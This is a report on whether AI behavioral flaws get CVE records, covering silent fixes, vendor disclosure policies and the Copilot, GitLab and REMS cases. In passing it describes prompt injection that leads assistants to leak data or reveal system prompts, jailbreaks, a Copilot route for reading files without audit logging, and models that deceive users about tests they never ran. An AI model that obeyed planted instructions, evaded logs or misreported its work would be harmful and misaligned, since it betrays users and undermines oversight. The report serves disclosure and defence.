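# Silent fixes and missing public advisories for flaws in AI behavior

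## What a security advisory records and what a behavioral flaw is

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a vulnerability in a product, lists the affected versions and explains how to fix it. It usually carries a CVE identifier, a unique number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a voluntary international catalog of security flaws. Anyone who runs the software can look up the number to find out whether the vulnerability affects them.

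When an AI model develops a behavioral flaw, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did when it began flattering users in April 2025, the developer rewrites the chatbot's instructions or alters the model behind it. The developer may explain what happened in a blog post, as OpenAI did, or publish nothing, but it does not normally file a numbered record that lists the affected versions and a fixed version.

### From private report to public record

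*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the usual process in software security. A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it to the vendor first, and the public learns of it only after the vendor has had enough time to deal with it. During this embargo, the vendor prepares a fix, and the researcher and vendor often agree on a date for going public.

The identifier comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization permitted to assign CVE identifiers for a defined set of products. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts 510 CNAs from 42 countries. Many make the products they cover. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, the CNA whose remit best fits the product, often the maker, gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already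 public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. A maker that is not a CNA can ask MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the program's secretariat, for an identifier. MITRE will also take a request from the finder if the maker refuses to ask or the finder cannot reach the maker.

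According to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, an identifier starts as "reserved" and ends up either "published" or "rejected". Once a CNA has disclosed an identifier, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Another public page about the flaw must already exist or appear at the same time as the record. That page is often the maker's advisory, and a maker that is a CNA must keep its advisories or similar notices on a site that anyone can read without logging in.

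This leaves makers with a lot of control. Microsoft, for example, normally decides whether a bug in a Microsoft product counts as a vulnerability, gives it a number and writes the entry. A finder who disagrees can open a dispute, or go public and appeal to the Root. These options limit the maker's control, but only over flaws that somebody outside the company already knows about.

### What a CVE record contains

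Section 5 of the rules covers the contents of a record. "Must" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. Some of the items most useful to an outsider who wants to reconstruct a repair are only recommended.

A record must identify at least one product, by such details as the names of the supplier and the product, versions or dates, and must mark it as "affected" or, if nobody has established that yet, "unknown". It must include the type or cause of the vulnerability, although the 2026 revision lets a CNA leave this open while it cannot yet determine the answer. A prose description is mandatory, and so is at least one public reference other than the record itself. If the products in the record exist only as hosted services, the CNA must add a tag to that effect. (A hosted service is software that runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can change it without the customer installing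 anything.)

The rules recommend but do not require that the record include the fixed version. They also recommend that the CNA list the vulnerable versions, dates and components in enough detail to distinguish the vulnerability from others, and that it include a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of the kinds of error that lead to vulnerabilities. After publication, the CNA should update the record when something material changes, such as when a fix becomes available.

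The program has a good reason not to require a fixed version, since it is also meant to number vulnerabilities that have no fix yet. The date of the fix is on neither list. This hardly matters for software that people install, because the fixed version has a release date. But a hosted service may have no public version number from which to find the date.

### SearchLeak, field by field

SearchLeak, or CVE-2026-42824, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a company's email, calendars and files. The security firm Varonis found it and reported in *SearchLeak* (2026) that an attacker could steal emails, meeting details and internal documents from a victim who clicked on one crafted link. The vulnerability combined ordinary web bugs with a weakness in the AI, which followed instructions that the attacker had planted.

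Microsoft published its advisory, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on June 4, 2026, eleven days before Varonis told its side. The main fields look like this next to the rules:

| Field | Status in the rules | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | Mandatory | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Affected version | Recommended | "-" |
| Fixed version | Recommended | None |
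| Type or cause | Mandatory | Command injection |
| CWE category | Recommended | CWE-77 |
| Description | Mandatory | One sentence: an attacker without authorization can use command injection to obtain information over a network |
| Public reference | Mandatory | Microsoft's advisory |
| Hosted-service tag | Mandatory where it applies | Present |
| Date of the fix | Absent | None |

Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a readable rendering of the record, shows the lone hyphen in the version field. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, shows the tag and the single reference. Microsoft's advisory adds that the company had already "fully mitigated" the flaw, that customers did not need to do anything, and that it published the notice for transparency.

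A few years earlier, there would probably have been no record. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes the older custom among cloud providers, which was to disclose nothing if customers had no action to take. Microsoft then promised to issue identifiers for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. The promise covers only vulnerabilities that Microsoft itself rates as critical. It rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it 6.5 out of 10, a medium score, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's shared scale.

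### Four uses of a record

To people outside the company, a record like this is useful in four ways, and SearchLeak's serves some of them much better than others.

A security advisory can show which versions had the flaw. The CVE Program's *Azure Local Disconnected Operations (ALDO) Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), which covers a Microsoft product that customers install, lists the affected versions as 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2604.2.25645. An administrator can compare that range with the version number on their own machine. SearchLeak's record has only a hyphen where the range would be, so a customer can't use it to tell whether Copilot was already exposed in, say, January.

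A record can also date the fix. For SearchLeak, the advisory shows only that Microsoft had finished the fix by June 4. Microsoft reserved the number on April 30, but that date may not indicate when it learned of the flaw, because it reserved the Azure Local number on the same day and may have been setting aside a batch. Journalists sometimes have better dates. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives both dates for an earlier Copilot flaw, which the same Varonis researcher reported in August 2025 and Microsoft patched in January 2026.

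The third use is tracking recurrence, the return of a flaw after its developer reported it fixed. A number lets people identify the returning flaw as the same one. In March 2026 Microsoft had published another record for the same product, the CVE Program's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), with the same title as SearchLeak's and the same hyphen in place of a version. The two numbers distinguish the flaws, but readers can't tell from the title, product and version alone whether the flaws are related. The rules also let a CNA either treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability or keep the old number.

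Finally, a record gives others a starting point for checking the repair. With installable software, a researcher can run the old and new versions side by side. This mostly fails with a hosted AI model because, as Cattell and colleagues point out, users cannot see the version and cannot reproduce the problem once the provider has fixed it. Even so, a thin record lets anyone see disagreements about a flaw and take a side. The change log in CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) includes a second severity assessment from June 8, which rated SearchLeak 7.5 on the premise that the attack needed no action from the victim. Microsoft based its score on the opposite premise and is probably right, since Varonis describes an attack that involves a click.

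### What counts as a behavioral flaw

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that, when exploited, harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A chatbot that flatters its users doesn't fit this definition well, which is partly why most such problems never get a CVE identifier. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a wider term, *flaw*, for any unexpected behavior of a model that falls "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". *Intent* means the system's stated purpose and intended uses, and *scope* means the limits of its operation, including what its makers did not design it to do.

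*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a shared system for reporting AI flaws, defines a flaw more broadly, as a condition or behavior that allows a violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It separates a flaw from an *incident*, a real-world event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A flaw may exist for months before it causes an incident.

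The two definitions differ when the developer has written nothing down. Under the narrower one, if a developer never states what its model is for, it is hard to show that any behavior falls outside that purpose. The word "implicit" in the other definition closes that gap but invites arguments about what the unwritten policy was. In this report, a behavioral flaw is a tendency of an AI model to act outside what its developer intended or stated, whether or not an attacker provokes it. Examples include sycophancy, which is flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy, and deception, such as reporting a test the model never ran. Copilot's tendency to follow planted instructions also fits the definition, so behavioral flaws and security vulnerabilities overlap. SearchLeak received a CVE record because this behavior, together with the web bugs, let data out.

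The word *tendency* is there because everyone expects machine-learning systems to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report that one unwanted email got through is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Some outputs, though, are so bad that a single occurrence is worth reporting. Most cases fall between these extremes, and Cattell and colleagues warn that a vendor can reject a valid report by claiming, based on statistics that no outsider can verify, that the system is performing within its normal limits.

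It is also hard to say when a behavioral flaw has been repaired, because a model has no sharp boundary between an exploited and a non-exploited state. Suppose a chatbot used to flatter users in one conversation out of five and now does so in one out of fifty. It has clearly improved, but whether the flaw is fixed depends on a threshold that someone has to choose, so a "fixed version" field means little unless the developer also publishes that threshold.

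Researchers can already report many of these flaws. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that most allow some form of public disclosure. But they found little evidence that developers publish the reports themselves or pass them to competitors whose models could share the same weakness. So researchers can report behavioral flaws privately, but there is mostly no public record of them.

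### Models, versions and silent changes

A record has to identify what it describes, and "the model" is ambiguous. A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Its *system prompt* is the set of instructions the developer places before every conversation. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the weights from changes to the system around them, such as a new system prompt, a different safety filter or a new rule for routing requests. Any of these changes can alter what users see, and a developer can change the system prompt without changing the weights.

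A model's name may not identify its version. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, with a name that always refers to that version. An *alias* is a name that stays the same while the version behind it can change. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of deepseek-chat, a name that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered continuously since May 2024 for several successive versions. An undated complaint about deepseek-chat could refer to any of them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need the model, the version, the user's location and the channel through which the user reached the model, yet most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

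A *silent update* is any undisclosed change to a deployed AI system that alters its behavior, whether or not it corrects a flaw. A *silent fix* is a change that a developer makes to correct a flaw without a public notice that names the flaw, the affected version and the date. A change is often both, but not always. If a developer announces a new snapshot with a "more natural tone" and doesn't mention that the previous one flattered people, the fix is silent even though the update was announced. An unannounced change made to save computing costs is a silent update but not a silent fix. Microsoft's handling of SearchLeak was partly silent under the second definition, since the company named the flaw but gave neither a version nor the date of the repair.

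## Why the CVE system leaves out most behavioral flaws

SearchLeak qualified for a CVE record because an attacker could use it to steal data. Most behavioral flaws don't involve theft, and many don't involve an attacker. Several recommendations in the CVE rules discourage giving such flaws a record, though no rule excludes them by name, and the maker is usually the first to apply those recommendations. Some large providers also don't normally assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services when customers have nothing to install.

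### A flattering chatbot under the CNA rules

Suppose an update makes a hosted chatbot praise hopeless business plans and agree with users who are wrong about their medication. A user reports this and requests a CVE identifier. Whoever handles the request must apply version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's operational rules, starting by deciding whether the chatbot has a vulnerability.

The definition in rule 4.1 has two parts, the first of which is the familiar test of harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The flattering chatbot doesn't leak anything or go down. Integrity comes closest to applying, since users get worse information than before, but in security the word normally refers to unauthorized changes to data or systems, and nobody has tampered with this chatbot.

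The other part of the definition adds behaviors that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". This is broad, because behavior counts and the policy can be unwritten. If the developer has told the public that its chatbot should be honest rather than flattering, the new version clearly violates a policy, but it is much harder to argue that this is a *security* policy. Longpre and colleagues use a similarly worded definition of an AI flaw that isn't limited to security, and sycophancy fits it easily.

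Rule 4.1.2 states the security requirement more explicitly, recommending that CNAs not treat a behavior as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. Its examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, and other violations of security policy. Flattery alone has none of these effects, but eligibility depends on what the model has the power to do as well as on how it behaves. If a flattering model runs a company's payments and gives in to a stranger who keeps insisting that he is the finance director, the stranger has gained access, and the model's habit of agreeing with people looks a lot like a vulnerability.

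Another exclusion matters when somebody provokes the behavior, for example with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Under rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not count the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation of it has a vulnerability. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it is easy to read it as covering a safety filter that catches most harmful requests and misses some. The program revised the rule in August 2026 to clarify how it treats such bypasses.

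If the developer is a CNA, it normally answers all these questions first, under its right of first refusal in rule 4.2.1. If it finds no vulnerability, a Root would probably agree, since the Root uses the same definition. The developer's decision carries more weight if it does find one, because rule 4.1.1 recommends that CNAs accept a supplier's own finding that a vulnerability exists. So a developer that wanted to assign a CVE ID to its sycophancy problem might meet little resistance, even though rule 4.1.2 advises against it.

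Significant harm alone doesn't qualify a behavioral flaw for a CVE ID. Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends that CNAs disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires other parties to act or assess their risk. But the rule applies only to problems that already count as vulnerabilities, which must have a security impact. A model that agrees with someone's mistaken ideas about medication can cause significant harm without meeting that requirement.

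The developer may not refuse simply because the product is an AI model. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to decide on the type of technology alone, and it lists artificial intelligence, machine learning and cloud services as examples. Most of the rules that count against the chatbot, by contrast, are recommendations that leave room for judgment, and some of the guidance on judgment favors inclusion:

- Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that has made a good-faith effort and still can't decide should assign an identifier, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.
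- Under rule 4.4.4, if a consensus develops around such an issue, the program must consider changing its rules.
- Rule 4.1.13 lets CNAs recognize new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. One of its examples is the use of plain-text protocols, about which attitudes have changed.

Under the most natural reading of the rules, a CNA would still refuse to assign a CVE ID for plain flattery. The case for refusal is weaker for deception. A coding assistant that reports security tests it never ran leaves its user with false records, and a company may rely on those records to decide whether its software is safe to release. A CNA could reasonably assign an ID or refuse one in that case.

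### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA would keep AI models out of the CVE system almost entirely. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the real vulnerabilities are in the applications that use a model and in the frameworks that load and run its weights.

NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three groups. Some describe ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, such as careless handling of user sessions. Others describe supply-chain problems, such as weights altered before the customer downloaded them, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain security tools. The rest describe statistical behaviors, such as memorization of training data, bias and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA regards these as inherent properties of models, which application designers have to contain.

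NVIDIA draws an analogy to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a field such as a search box. The database runs the commands as it should, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. NVIDIA argues that a model that responds badly to a malicious prompt is likewise only doing inference, and that the application should have controlled access or detected the prompt.

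Anyone considering a CVE for a model should, according to NVIDIA, ask two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and remedy it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

This argument is strong for weaknesses that all models share. An administrator would learn nothing new from a record that a certain model is open to jailbreaks, and would have no fixed version to install. NVIDIA is also right about malicious code hidden in a weight file, since converting the file to a safer format removes the danger without changing the model. The CVE system also already works well for bugs in frameworks. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller of the security firm Zafran points to recent bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which received ordinary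 CVE entries and patches.

The argument that behavioral flaws are common to all models is weaker for flaws specific to one version of one model. All chatbots flatter to some extent, but GPT-4o became markedly more flattering after a particular update in April 2025, so the answer to NVIDIA's question about specificity is plausibly yes. An identifier with dates would have helped people who had relied on the chatbot that month work out which answers to recheck. The case still falls outside the CVE system because no one has identified a security property that the flattery violated. NVIDIA's conclusion therefore still holds, but on much narrower grounds.

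The database analogy has a similar problem. A database that runs an injected command is doing what its designers wanted databases to do, but a chatbot that endorses a delusion is not doing what its developer wanted. NVIDIA can say that the model works as designed only because it counts the trained weights as the design, whatever they produce. If the design also includes the developer's stated intentions for the model's behavior, a behavioral flaw is by definition a departure from the design.

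It also matters who can repair the flaw. A business that builds an application on someone else's model can filter the output, but it can't retrain the model. If a thousand applications inherit the same flaw from the same weights, NVIDIA's approach would assign any CVEs to the applications, which could mean a thousand identifiers for one flaw. By contrast, CVE rule 4.2.13 assigns a single identifier to products that are vulnerable because they share the same code. Whether weights count as code under this rule is an open question, but the practical reason for using one identifier is the same.

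NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that an attacker has poisoned during training. An attacker might train an image classifier to mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE, because the compromised weights are a discrete artifact that people can track and the behavior is reproducible. Rule 4.1.8 also lets CNAs assign CVEs to products that someone has modified to be malicious.

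But a bad training run that nobody sabotaged also produces a discrete set of weights, and it can also produce behavior that testers can reproduce. No attacker planted that behavior, but that has never mattered much in the CVE system, since most software vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. So NVIDIA's exception, like its general argument, depends on whether the behavior has a security impact.

NVIDIA's other worry, that CVEs for models would add noise, has become more serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast by Cisco engineer Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. People who handle these records already complain about duplicates and false positives, and a large number of complaints about chatbots would make their work harder. Admitting only flaws serious enough for the developer to change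 a deployed model would probably add far fewer records, though only developers know how many.

### Red Hat's policy and the CVE Program's unfinished playbook

Red Hat, a software company that also supplies AI models, makes the same division in its severity ratings. It treats a weakness in an AI system as a security vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it rates such weaknesses from low to critical. It uses the term "AI safety issue" for unexpected behavior that affects none of these and falls outside the model's documented intent and scope, and it does not classify such issues as vulnerabilities.

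Red Hat uses a phrase about intent and scope to describe the problems it leaves out. Cattell and colleagues used almost the same phrase when they proposed a reporting process for flaws that the CVE system misses. They agree with Red Hat about which problems fall outside ordinary security but disagree about whether those problems need a comparable process.

Whether Red Hat treats a flaw as a vulnerability depends heavily on what caused it. Its lowest severity level covers attacks in which someone uses adversarial fine-tuning (further training with harmful data) to make a model give wrong or malicious answers, so Red Hat can rate such a flaw as a vulnerability. If the developer's own training produced the same wrong answers by accident, Red Hat would normally call the flaw a safety issue, even though the answers are just as bad for someone who acts on them.

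The CVE Program has been trying to settle these questions for its CNAs since August 2024, when it formed an AI working group, according to Keller. That December, the CVE Program (2024) reported that the group had developed a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for January 8 (CVE Program, 2025), the group was drafting a position for the board to review, which would then guide what the program told CNAs. Two weeks later, the CVE Program (2025) described continuing work on terminology, a series of blog posts and "guardrails" for assignment.

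By October the group had a draft playbook for organizations that release products that use AI. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October 1 list its main topics as prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group told the board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and they wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

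No finished playbook seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the program has had a more urgent AI problem, the growing number of bugs that AI tools find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on that subject in July 2026, and the CVE Program (2026) reported no clear consensus on how far to change its processes. Even if the playbook comes out, its October topics suggest it would include little about chatbots that flatter or deceive without an attacker involved.

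### Fixes that customers never install

A flaw with an obvious security impact can still get no CVE record because it is in a hosted service and customers have nothing to update. In January 2025, the CVE Program's board planned to propose a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs".

In 2024, Microsoft promised to assign CVE numbers to such flaws, but only to those it rates critical. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes what happened in 2025 to a flaw rated one step lower. It was written by Pistachio, the security-training company that reported the flaw.

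On July 4, an employee of Pistachio was using Microsoft 365 Copilot to test a feature the company was developing. The feature relied on the audit log, where organizations can look up who opened which file. When Copilot summarizes a file for someone, the log should show that Copilot opened it on that person's behalf, but sometimes the entry was missing. The employee found that a user could easily cause this on purpose by asking Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it. Someone about to leave for a competitor could have gone through company files this way without appearing in the log. Because entries also went missing by chance, a company's log could be incomplete even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

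Pistachio reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. On July 7, Microsoft's reporting portal showed that the company was trying to reproduce it. By July 10, Copilot's behavior had already changed, although the portal still showed the same status. When the employee asked what was going on, Microsoft moved the report to the next stage, "develop", without explanation. On August 2, it told Pistachio that a full fix would arrive on August 17 and that Pistachio could go public on August 18.

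The employee asked about a CVE identifier. Microsoft replied that it gives CVEs to fixes in security releases when customers need to take action, and that it would push this fix to Copilot automatically. When the employee pointed out that this didn't match Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft gave a different reason for not issuing a CVE, which was that it had rated the vulnerability "important", not "critical". On a call on August 14, Microsoft said it also had no plans to disclose the problem to customers.

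Pistachio also learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the flaw about a year earlier. So the gap in the logs may have lasted a year or more, and organizations had no notice from Microsoft to help them determine which of their records to distrust.

This is only Pistachio's side of the story. The company sells security products, and it did not establish whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it. Pistachio concedes that Microsoft's final explanation fits Microsoft's policy but objects to the policy itself, and the CVE rules support that objection well. Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosure when other parties need to take action *or assess their risk*. Customers couldn't repair Copilot, but a hospital that uses the log to comply with American health-privacy law would want to assess whether its records from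 before August 18 were complete. Microsoft first considered only whether customers needed to act, and later cited a severity rating instead of addressing what they needed to know.

The rule is only a recommendation, so Microsoft could decline without breaking it. After Pistachio's post made the flaw public, an outsider could still have taken the matter to a Root.

The AI Incident Database's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025) is a public entry outside the CVE system that reproduces Pistachio's post under incident number 1218. It preserves the story but doesn't replace a notice from Microsoft, because only Microsoft could say how many customers the gap affected and when it began. SearchLeak received a CVE record ten months later, but Microsoft rated that flaw critical, so the record doesn't show that Microsoft has lowered its threshold.

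### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is the type of behavioral flaw most likely to get a CVE. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them. The Common Weakness Enumeration has a category for this weakness, CWE-1427, which MITRE describes as a failure to construct prompts so that the model can distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. MITRE's description attributes the fault to the product that builds the prompt, even though it is the model that follows the injected instructions.

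One example is CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a confidential entry in a project's task list). Unlike SearchLeak's record, this one gives exact version ranges, from 16.0 to the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

GitLab's flaw was a discrete defect as well as a matter of the system's behavior, so Keller goes too far in writing that prompt injection cases typically get no CVE because they concern behavior and not a discrete defect. But Keller's example, a set of seven issues in ChatGPT that could leak personal data, shows how unevenly companies treat similar problems. The AI working group's early thinking, which Keller reports secondhand, would explain part of the difference. The group suggested that a prompt injection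 that only gets past a detection system should generally not receive a CVE, but one that exposes personal data or hidden functions could. This matches the distinction in the rules between an imperfect defense and a security impact.

A flaw in OpsTree REMS, a product with a chat assistant, is a borderline case. Another entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how a logged-in user could tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden system prompt. The record has a public date of September 20, 2026, covers versions through 1.0.0, and gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.3. The assistant behaved much like a jailbroken chatbot, disobeying its developer because a user asked it to. The flaw still got a CVE number, apparently because the hidden instructions needed protection and could help an attacker prepare further attacks.

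Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content usually involve no such secret. Even so, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, has published notices about them. In January 2025 it published a vulnerability note on "Time Bandit", a way around GPT-4o's safety guardrails, and in April 2025 another on jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. Each note has a number in CERT/CC's own series. A respected security body was therefore willing to describe these bypasses as vulnerabilities, although a CNA could easily have rejected them under rule 4.1.6.

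All these cases involve someone who wants the model to misbehave. Researchers who study the CVE list also tend to assume an adversary. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) classified records from 2021 to 2025 as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI. None of these classes obviously covers a model that misleads a user when no adversary is present.

### AI developers as numbering authorities

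OpenAI and Anthropic are both now CNAs, so each gets to decide first whether a flaw in its own products receives a CVE ID. Neither appointment has brought model behavior into the CVE system.

OpenAI's CVE assignment policy of November 20, 2025 covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). It expressly excludes problems of model behavior or content, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people who find them to separate channels. One is a bounty program for safety risks, which SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes as open to issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. A researcher may get paid for reporting such a flaw, but the report doesn't lead to a CVE number.

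The policy has two other limits. It covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so it excludes flaws that the company's own security team finds and fixes. OpenAI will also "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues", meaning problems on its own machines. ChatGPT runs on those machines, so this limit would exclude many of its flaws even if the policy covered behavior.

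The server-side exclusion is hard to reconcile with rule 4.2.3, which bars a CNA from refusing only because a product is a cloud service. OpenAI could reply that "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and that its real criterion is whether users need to act. A hosted OpenAI product does have at least one CVE, but it involves a deceptive web page rather than a deceptive model. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes CVE-2025-7021, a flaw in the web version of OpenAI's Operator that let an attacker capture passwords with a fake full-screen browser display.

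OpenAI's written exclusion helps outsiders in one way. When a flaw is already public and the CNA has documented in advance that it won't assign an identifier, rule 4.2.1.2 sends the decision to a Root without the usual 72-hour wait for a reply. A researcher with a serious behavioral flaw could use this to get a ruling from someone other than the developer, though showing a security impact would still be difficult.

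Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Its scope covers vulnerabilities in the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. "Services" seems to include its hosted chatbot, Claude. But a CNA's scope only determines whose products it may assign CVE IDs for. Whether a behavior is a vulnerability still depends on the general CVE rules, so the broad wording doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing CVE records about Claude's behavior.

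The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI developers would assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities that their models discover in other organizations' software, not to flaws in the models' own behavior. The developers must supply reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings, and list affected versions in the most usable form they can. They may not assign IDs to flaws in the products of a supplier that is itself a CNA. The board confirmed that the pilot operates within the existing rules and scopes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 19.

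Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard tracks bugs that Claude finds in other people's code. Anthropic (2026) reported there that by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. The dashboard also gives details of individual findings once their disclosure period has ended. It does not cover flaws in Claude's own behavior.

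## How developers change the behavior of a deployed model

Developers usually fix a bug in installed software with a single patch that has a version number. A developer that wants its chatbot to stop flattering people has more options. Without changing the model itself, it can edit the system prompt, filter the model's inputs or outputs, or send some conversations to a different model. It can also return to an earlier version, train the model again with different rewards, or clean up the training data for the next model.

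### From the user's message to the answer

When someone sends a message to a hosted chatbot, the provider's software first places the system prompt in front of it, sometimes along with saved notes about the user. A filter may check the message, and a router may send it to one of several models. Another filter may check the model's response before the user sees it.

The model's part in this is to assign probabilities to possible responses:

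p(response | system prompt, message; weights)

The probability that a model gives a flattering response depends on the system prompt, the user's message and the model's weights. Developers can edit the system prompt, which changes one of the inputs, or train the model further, which changes the weights and therefore how the model responds to every input. They can also route requests to another model with different weights, or use an output filter to discard some responses after the model has produced them.

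The same model can also behave differently in a company's own chatbot and in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Abraham and Bucknall call these surface-layer differences. API customers can write their own system prompts. *When AI guardrails backfire* (2026), an essay on AI governance, notes that Anthropic's updates to the system prompt of its web and mobile apps don't apply to the API. So a developer can fix a flaw in its own app while it remains in products that other companies have built on the same model.

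### Fixes around the model

An edit to the system prompt takes little work and takes effect as soon as the provider deploys it, but its side effects are hard to predict. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it knew the model tended to be wordy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one of its remedies, a new line in the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and Anthropic shipped the change on April 16. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on April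 20.

Two other changes that spring altered Claude Code's behavior without touching the prompt or the weights. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, because long delays made the program look frozen. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce at first.

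A filter is a separate check, often a small AI model, that blocks or replaces certain messages or responses. It suits content that is easy to recognize, such as instructions for making a weapon. Flattery is harder to filter because, for example, whether praise for a business plan is excessive depends on how good the plan is. Filters also block some harmless content. Outsiders may notice refusals, or differences between two products that use the same model. For example, Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API doesn't have this filter. But outsiders can't inspect the filters, so they can't easily tell when a provider has changed one.

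With routing, a provider could send conversations that show signs of distress to a more cautious model. The original model would keep its flaw, which would still affect any conversation the router missed. Users might also get slower answers or a sudden change of tone. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses in its API responses how it routed the request. Even a user who noticed the switch couldn't be sure it was a repair, since *When AI guardrails backfire* lists task type, company policy and rate limits among the possible reasons for routing.

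### Fixes to the model

A rollback, which returns the model to an earlier version, is the simplest way to undo a bad update. It also removes the update's improvements, and it fixes the flaw only if the earlier version didn't have it.

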